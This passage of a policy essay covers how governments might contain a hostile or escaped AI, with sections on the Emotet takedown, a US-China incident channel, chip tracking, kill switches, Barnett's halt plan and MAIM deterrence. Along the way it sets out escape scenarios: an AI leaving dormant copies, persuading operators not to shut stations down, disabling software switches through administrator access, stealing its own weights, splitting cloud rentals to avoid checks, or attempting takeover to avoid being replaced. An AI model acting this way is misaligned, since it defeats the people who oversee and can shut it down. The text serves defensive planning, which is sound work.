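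Governments also have to neutralise the threat before they switch the networks and power back on, or they will be back where they were before the shutdown. After an accident, this may be as simple as disabling the feature that let the agents coordinate, but a hostile AI may have left dormant copies behind. Meanwhile, the restrictions themselves do harm, since a long power cut could stop life-support equipment and leave shops without food.

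Gruetzemacher therefore emphasises preparation, which could also make some otherwise hopeless situations recoverable. Engineers could build autonomous machines that act only with a cryptographic authorisation enforced by their hardware, and power stations that people can always shut down by hand. A clever AI might still persuade the operators not to shut a station down. Reserves of food and medicine would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because it would kill fewer people.

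Gruetzemacher also thinks that good preparation might deter an AI from trying to take control. Generous and colleagues doubt that an uncontrolled AI would fear punishment, but his argument doesn't require it to. An AI with a goal would have reason to avoid an attempt that was likely to fail. Deterrence works only if the AI estimates its chances accurately and has a better alternative. An AI that expected its developer to replace it the following week might try even with poor odds.

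The framework's main weakness is that nobody may know which category an incident belongs to while it is happening. Officials might give up because they wrongly thought control could not be regained, or shut down a continent's power for nothing because they wrongly thought it could. The framework also leaves out detection, verification and most questions of international politics, which are largely the subjects that troubled the players in RAND's exercise.

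### The Emotet takedown

Police have already removed unwanted programs from computers in many countries. One of the best-known cases is Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware, including programs that lock a victim's files for ransom. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

On January 27, 2021, Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that authorities from eight countries had taken over the several hundred servers around the world that controlled computers infected with the Emotet malware. The countries were the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. The infected computers were redirected to machines the police controlled. German police then used Emotet's update system to send out a file that removed the malware on April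 25.

The seizure was quick, but German investigators had opened their case about 29 months earlier, in August 2018. In November 2021, less than ten months after the seizure, security researchers found that another criminal network, TrickBot, was installing new versions of Emotet. The police had contained the botnet and cleaned the computers, but in Gruetzemacher's terms they had not finished neutralising the threat, because some of the people who could rebuild it were still free.

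The comparison fits the botnet Amodei fears quite well, as long as the AI directs it from a data centre. Investigators could look for the machines sending the commands, as they did with Emotet. If the data centre belonged to a cooperative company, shutting it down might take hours instead of years.

The Emotet takedown is a much worse model if every infected machine runs its own copy of the AI. Emotet's programs depended on central servers, but the copies in the University of Toronto worm experiment could choose new targets without them. Police could not remove such copies by taking over one update system. The copies might also notice the operation and change their methods, which Emotet's programs could not do on their own.

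An AI would be easier to find in other respects. Emotet was small enough to hide on an ordinary office computer, but a capable model would be more conspicuous. Governments would also put far more effort into an emergency that threatened millions of lives than they put into Emotet, and they might finish in weeks what took the German investigators more than two years.

The eight countries were mostly allies, and all of them wanted the criminals stopped. Neither China nor Russia took part. If an AI had copies on Chinese machines, a similar group would have to ask the Chinese government for help or break into the machines.

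### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up the kind of contact that RAND's players had wanted: a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the governments' statements, which are nearly the same, though the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government uses "AI".

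The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it may not be working yet. In a speech on November 10, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were creating a direct line through which each could quickly tell the other about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) also describes the channel as planned.

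Important details were still missing that month. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who supports a hotline. He thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure.

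A bare denial would achieve little, since a government that had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. For example, Washington might believe there is a 30 percent chance that an attack from China was deliberate. It might expect Beijing to call and blame an accident 90 percent of the time if the attack was an accident, and 60 percent of the time if it was deliberate. After such a call, the probability of a deliberate attack falls only to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 22 percent. If the call came with records that a lying government could fake only 10 percent of the time, the probability would fall below 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the two governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence to share.

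Governments can't use a hotline to warn each other about an incident that a company has kept to itself or hasn't noticed. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. Some states have such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of only 15 million dollars a year, compared with nearly 90 million for the UK AI Security Institute. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides the supervision of AI among several agencies, with no single specialised body.

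The channel also connects only two governments, to discuss their own models. It might help greatly if an American company's AI reached Chinese computers. It is less clear who should call whom if criminals in a third country released an AI based on published weights, or if neither government knew where the model came from. Other affected countries would be left out unless someone told them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, just after the United States had restricted remote access to its chips, a restriction China opposed. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military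 SI* found no written statement of this. By late November neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

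## Measures that would keep a dangerous AI within a state's reach

A hotline between governments helps only after an AI has caused trouble, but governments and companies could act earlier to make the one-state limit closer to true. The access claim is more likely to hold if a company guards its weights well, and the location claim is more likely to hold if a government knows where the chips are. Cloud companies can limit how much computing power an AI rents by checking their customers. These measures do little to limit an AI's reach, which requires only an internet connection.

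Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 possible measures and grade how ready the technology for each one is. Fifteen get a high grade, which means that no technical obstacle remains. Twelve get a medium grade, which means that they would take significant effort, and eight get a low grade, which means that there is no working prototype. The grades are preliminary and leave out politics, so a measure with a high grade may still be impossible to agree on. The table shows the measures that matter most for limiting a hostile AI to one state's resources.

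| Measure | Claim it affects | Technical readiness in 2025 | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights against theft | Access | Medium | Each leading developer |
| Limiting the release of dangerous open models | Access | High | Every country with a capable developer |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Access | Low | Developers and chip makers |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Quantity | Not graded | Nearly every cloud company |
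| Records of chip shipments | Location | High | Chip makers, sellers and importing countries |
| Chips that report their own location | Location | Low | Chip makers |
| Switches that turn off a data centre's chips | Location | High | The operator and its government |

### Protecting weights against theft

A country can improve the security of its own companies' model weights without any other country's agreement. A developer might keep the weights on fewer machines, let fewer employees handle them and restrict how much data can leave the building. These precautions slow research, so companies in a race are reluctant to adopt them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and Wildeford thinks China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

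The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights. Neither law specifies how skilled a thief the protection has to stop.

The United States nearly went further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most countries and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), the Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, because the department thought it would stifle innovation.

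Security designed to stop outsiders from stealing an AI's weights may not stop the AI from stealing them itself. A model has to run on machines that hold its weights, and in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator powers over some of the company's machines. A company would therefore have to guard the weights against its own agents as well as spies. Making models run only on particular hardware would help against both, because stolen weights would be useless without the right chips, but nobody had a working way to do this in 2025.

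### Limiting what developers publish

Stopping the open release of a dangerous model is technically simple, since the developer only has to keep the model file private. It can still run the model on its own computers for a limited group of users. But defenders then can't run the model themselves, the way Hugging Face ran an open Chinese model after the July attack.

Governments would also have to define "dangerous". The June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models shows how hard this is. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the Commerce Department's letter was unclear about whether the controls covered the models themselves, their use or both. They add that no leading model could meet a standard of resisting every jailbreak. A rule based on what a model can do after a jailbreak would be more realistic, but it would need reliable tests, and Barnett and colleagues give the work of defining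 such thresholds only a medium grade.

A release limit also needs the support of every country with a capable developer, and the United States has already decided against a ban on open weights.

### Checking who rents computing power

Banks have to check who their customers are, and governments could require the same of cloud companies. Barnett and colleagues would extend such checks to online financial services and freelance-work websites, which an AI might use to earn money. Some of these services might ask for proof that the customer is human.

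How much cloud companies' checks on customers achieve depends heavily on how many chips a customer must rent to trigger one. METR's imagined population of AI copies could rent about 11,400 chips. If checks started at 750 chips, the copies could avoid them all by splitting their rental among 16 accounts. If checks started at eight chips, no unchecked account could run a single copy of a typical leading model. But cloud companies would then have to check a great many students, small businesses and researchers, who would lose some privacy and have to wait for approval.

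Determined customers already get around restrictions. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services, according to Dodge and Hochberg. Customers in China also kept using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI banned the region. These cases involved human customers, but an AI could use the same kind of intermediary or pay a person to pass the identity check.

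The American rule on remote access doesn't close this gap, because it concerns customers' nationality and not whether an AI is using the account.

### Tracking chips

Chip makers and sellers could keep records of where each chip goes, and inspectors could compare the records with what they find in data centres. Governments have the technology to start this now. The records are of little use if somebody lies about a chip's destination, so researchers also want chips with a built-in way to verify their location.

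One way to check a chip's location would be to measure how long it takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A quick answer to a server in Singapore would show that a chip was not in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, but it would be hard to establish whether the chip was in Singapore or neighbouring Johor. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it in a machine closer to the server.

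Barnett wants governments to require the next generation of chips to include a mechanism that proves their location. He argues that the mechanism must always be on, and that a chip should stop working if it can't prove its location, because an owner could otherwise disable the mechanism before moving the chip.

Chips already in use would lack the mechanism, and most of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 might still work three years later. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, they will be only about 6 percent of the total by then, but a hostile AI would need a certain number of chips regardless of how many others exist.

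Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent instead. This would keep the chips in large data centres that governments can find, but it would also let more people use them from other countries. A government that followed this advice would therefore need the identity checks as well.

Existing law mostly tries to keep chips out of particular countries through American export licences. Other countries have to help enforce these controls, sometimes with ordinary laws. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going.

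### Switching machines off

To shut down an AI, investigators first have to find out which machines it is using, for example by tracing the internet addresses its messages come from. Barnett and colleagues think this could be fairly simple if the AI is in a few data centres, but might be practically impossible if it is spread across home computers or a botnet.

A data centre could have a switch that turns off its chips or cuts the connections between them. The switch should not depend on the data centre's own software, since a hostile AI with administrator access might disable the switch. A physical switch that a guard can operate would be safer, especially if the staff practise using it.

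Fast shutdown switches also create risks. A foreign government or criminal might trigger one to interrupt the services that run in the data centre, and officials might use one in response to a false alarm. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make both less likely, but would slow the response to a real emergency.

The export law behind the June order was not written to turn off machines. A government that wants a reliable shutdown would do better to decide in advance who can order it, how quickly the operator must obey and who checks that the chips are off.

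### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett analyses what could make such measures impossible later. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, so he starts from the view that governments may well need to stop it. The paper's recommendations are more modest and would mainly preserve the option of a halt.

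The halt itself would work as follows:

1. Governments ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation.
2. They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and send new chips only there.
3. Monitors check that nobody is using these chips for banned training.
4. Governments restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less computation.
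5. Each country lets the others verify that it is complying.

Barnett finds 15 ways governments could lose this option and sorts them into four groups. He considers only five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of chips | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Training limits becoming ineffective | 2 | 2 | 0 |
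| Dangerous models coming into existence | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of political support | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Governments could lose track of chips if smugglers move them or new factories open in countries that refuse inspection. Training limits become ineffective as methods improve, and governments can't withdraw a better method once researchers know it. Nobody can prove that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted, especially after its developer has published it or it has copied itself to other computers. Political support for restrictions may fade if people come to depend on AI or if companies lobby against them, but a later government could tighten them again.

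These problems make each other worse. Better training methods do more damage if many chips are untracked, and a war between the United States and China would end inspections just when both countries had more reason to build dangerous systems.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. This is a reasonable argument for cheap preparations, such as keeping records of chips, but a weaker one for expensive restrictions, because anyone could use it at any time to justify almost any restriction.

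Barnett would rather restrict training than inference because far fewer places can train a leading model than can run one. If all the world's chips in January 2026 had been in clusters of 100,000, there would have been 150 clusters to watch, compared with nearly 1.9 million if they had been in clusters of eight, each of which can run a copy. A running model may also do research that makes its successor cheaper to train. And if governments restrict training in time, people can keep using existing models, which makes the restrictions easier to accept.

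This last advantage depends on existing models being safe enough to leave alone. Barnett assumes they are, but he also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos may still fall short of Barnett's definition, but governments that wait much longer may have to police inference anyway.

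### The case against an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg think an agreement with China to limit AI would be a disaster for the United States. They argue that American courts would enforce it while the Chinese government would ignore it. China is also behind in advanced chips and leading models, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. Dodge and Hochberg compare the agreement to the Treaty of Versailles, whose limits on German arms the victors failed to enforce, and to arms treaties that the Soviet Union violated.

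Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible. An inspector can count missiles but can't tell from a model's weights whether it is being used to write a legal brief or to plan an attack on a company's email accounts, because the weights are the same in both cases. The two instead propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking machines, cloud access and skilled workers. They acknowledge that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument, with their editing.

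Dodge and Hochberg's point about verification is a strong objection to a treaty that permits some uses of a model and bans others. It is a weaker objection to Barnett's plan, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to detect. Dodge and Hochberg also want to control those chips, but their examples of smuggling and cloud access suggest that this is difficult too without China's cooperation. Denying chips to China would also do nothing about a hostile AI in an American data centre.

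Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that leaders would accept similar inspections of AI today. They might if they came to fear an uncontrolled AI more than they feared each other, but the inspectors would also want to enter military data centres, which hold secrets unrelated to AI.

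An agreement could have serious drawbacks even if everybody obeyed it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI and delay some of its benefits. A repressive government could also easily abuse some of the measures, such as tracking where leading researchers work and monitoring their computers.

### Deterring projects by threatening sabotage

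A government that can't get its rival to accept inspections might threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, could dominate the others. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. They therefore expect other states to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that foresaw this would have a reason not to start.

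The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM differs because the sabotage comes before the dangerous system exists. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to more destructive methods if the project continued. Among these methods, IAPS lists cutting data centres' cables, killing researchers, firing missiles and, at the extreme, using nuclear weapons.

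This can work only if states can find each other's projects and attack them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that outsiders must be able to notice a project while there is still time to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja believe today's projects are vulnerable enough. The hardware costs billions of dollars, and the sites are so big and give off so much heat that a state could not easily move them underground.

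MAIM therefore depends on the location claim being true of training, and it largely is. It is less secure for a finished model, which can run on a few chips. If a state bombed the data centre that trained a dangerous AI after a copy had already gone abroad, the state would have started a war without removing the AI.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states may not be able to watch each other well enough. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a public cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a real race that depended on a new method instead of more chips. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less hardware than comparable American models, surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

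If dangerous AI projects are rare, even good intelligence leads to many false alarms, and states that act on it would often attack harmless projects. Suppose states watch 1,000 AI projects, of which 50 are attempts to dominate the world. Spies correctly identify 90 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly suspect 10 percent of the others, so they suspect 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. If states attacked every suspected project, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit harmless ones, and five dangerous projects would continue. Real spies may do better or worse than this.

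### Critics and replies

Oscar Delaney's IAPS analysis breaks the prediction that MAIM will happen into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they would, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will happen.

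The result is one analyst's judgement, and it changes a lot with the inputs. If all three probabilities were 80 percent, MAIM would be slightly more likely than not. The premises show how MAIM could fail. China might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by stealing the leader's weights. The United States might advance in such small steps that no single step seemed worth a war.

In an earlier critique written with Delaney, Wildeford points out that nobody can say exactly which advance in AI would justify a missile strike, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious. A state might also train its models in hidden or widely scattered data centres. Even a cyberattack could be very dangerous, because American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one.

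Hendrycks and Khoja reply that one usable red line is a large group of AI systems designing its own successors without human help. They write that most projections suggest this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested where the limit is. They argue that the risk of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

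They also say that MAIM works even if nobody identifies the attacker, because the sabotage still stops the project. This is true of the sabotage itself, but the targeted government might wrongly blame a third country and retaliate against it.

MAIM also conflicts with protecting model weights. IAPS notes that people who want MAIM to work might keep AI projects below the highest level of security so that rivals could observe and disrupt them. But spies who can get in to observe a project may also be able to copy its weights. A policy that kept projects vulnerable to sabotage could therefore help a dangerous model spread to a second country.

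Some researchers want to reduce the motive for sabotage instead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, backed by rules that would have serious consequences if broken. They recognise that a country might abandon the promise once it was much stronger or had new leaders, but think that even partial reassurance could prevent a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer making the AI industry more resilient, which would also reduce what an attacker could gain. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

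### What still works in each case

MAIM is meant to deter governments, so it would do little against an AI that has escaped the control of all of them. It is more relevant when a state shelters or arms an AI, because other states can threaten the host even if the AI cannot be deterred. The other measures depend just as much on who controls the machines. The table assumes that the AI is already hostile and that governments adopted the measures beforehand.

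| Measure | Inside one state that wants to stop it | Spread over several states | Sheltered by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Helps keep copies from leaving | Too late for this model, but protects stronger ones | Keeps the host from stealing other countries' models |
| Limits on open release | Work if the model is still closed | Too late if the weights are public | Fail if the host decides to publish |
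| Identity checks on cloud customers | Make it harder to rent machines abroad | Slow its growth where companies apply them | Limit what it can rent outside the host country |
| Chip tracking | Gives inspectors a list of sites | Shows which governments need to act | Gives an estimate of the host's chips, without access to them |
| Emergency shutdown | Works if operators still control the machines | Works only where each government cooperates | Fails unless the host changes its mind |
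| Limits on training | Help prevent a stronger successor | Help prevent one at large sites | Work only if the host accepts inspectors or lacks chips |
| Threats of sabotage | Unnecessary | Of little use, with no single government to threaten | Might persuade the host, but could start a war |
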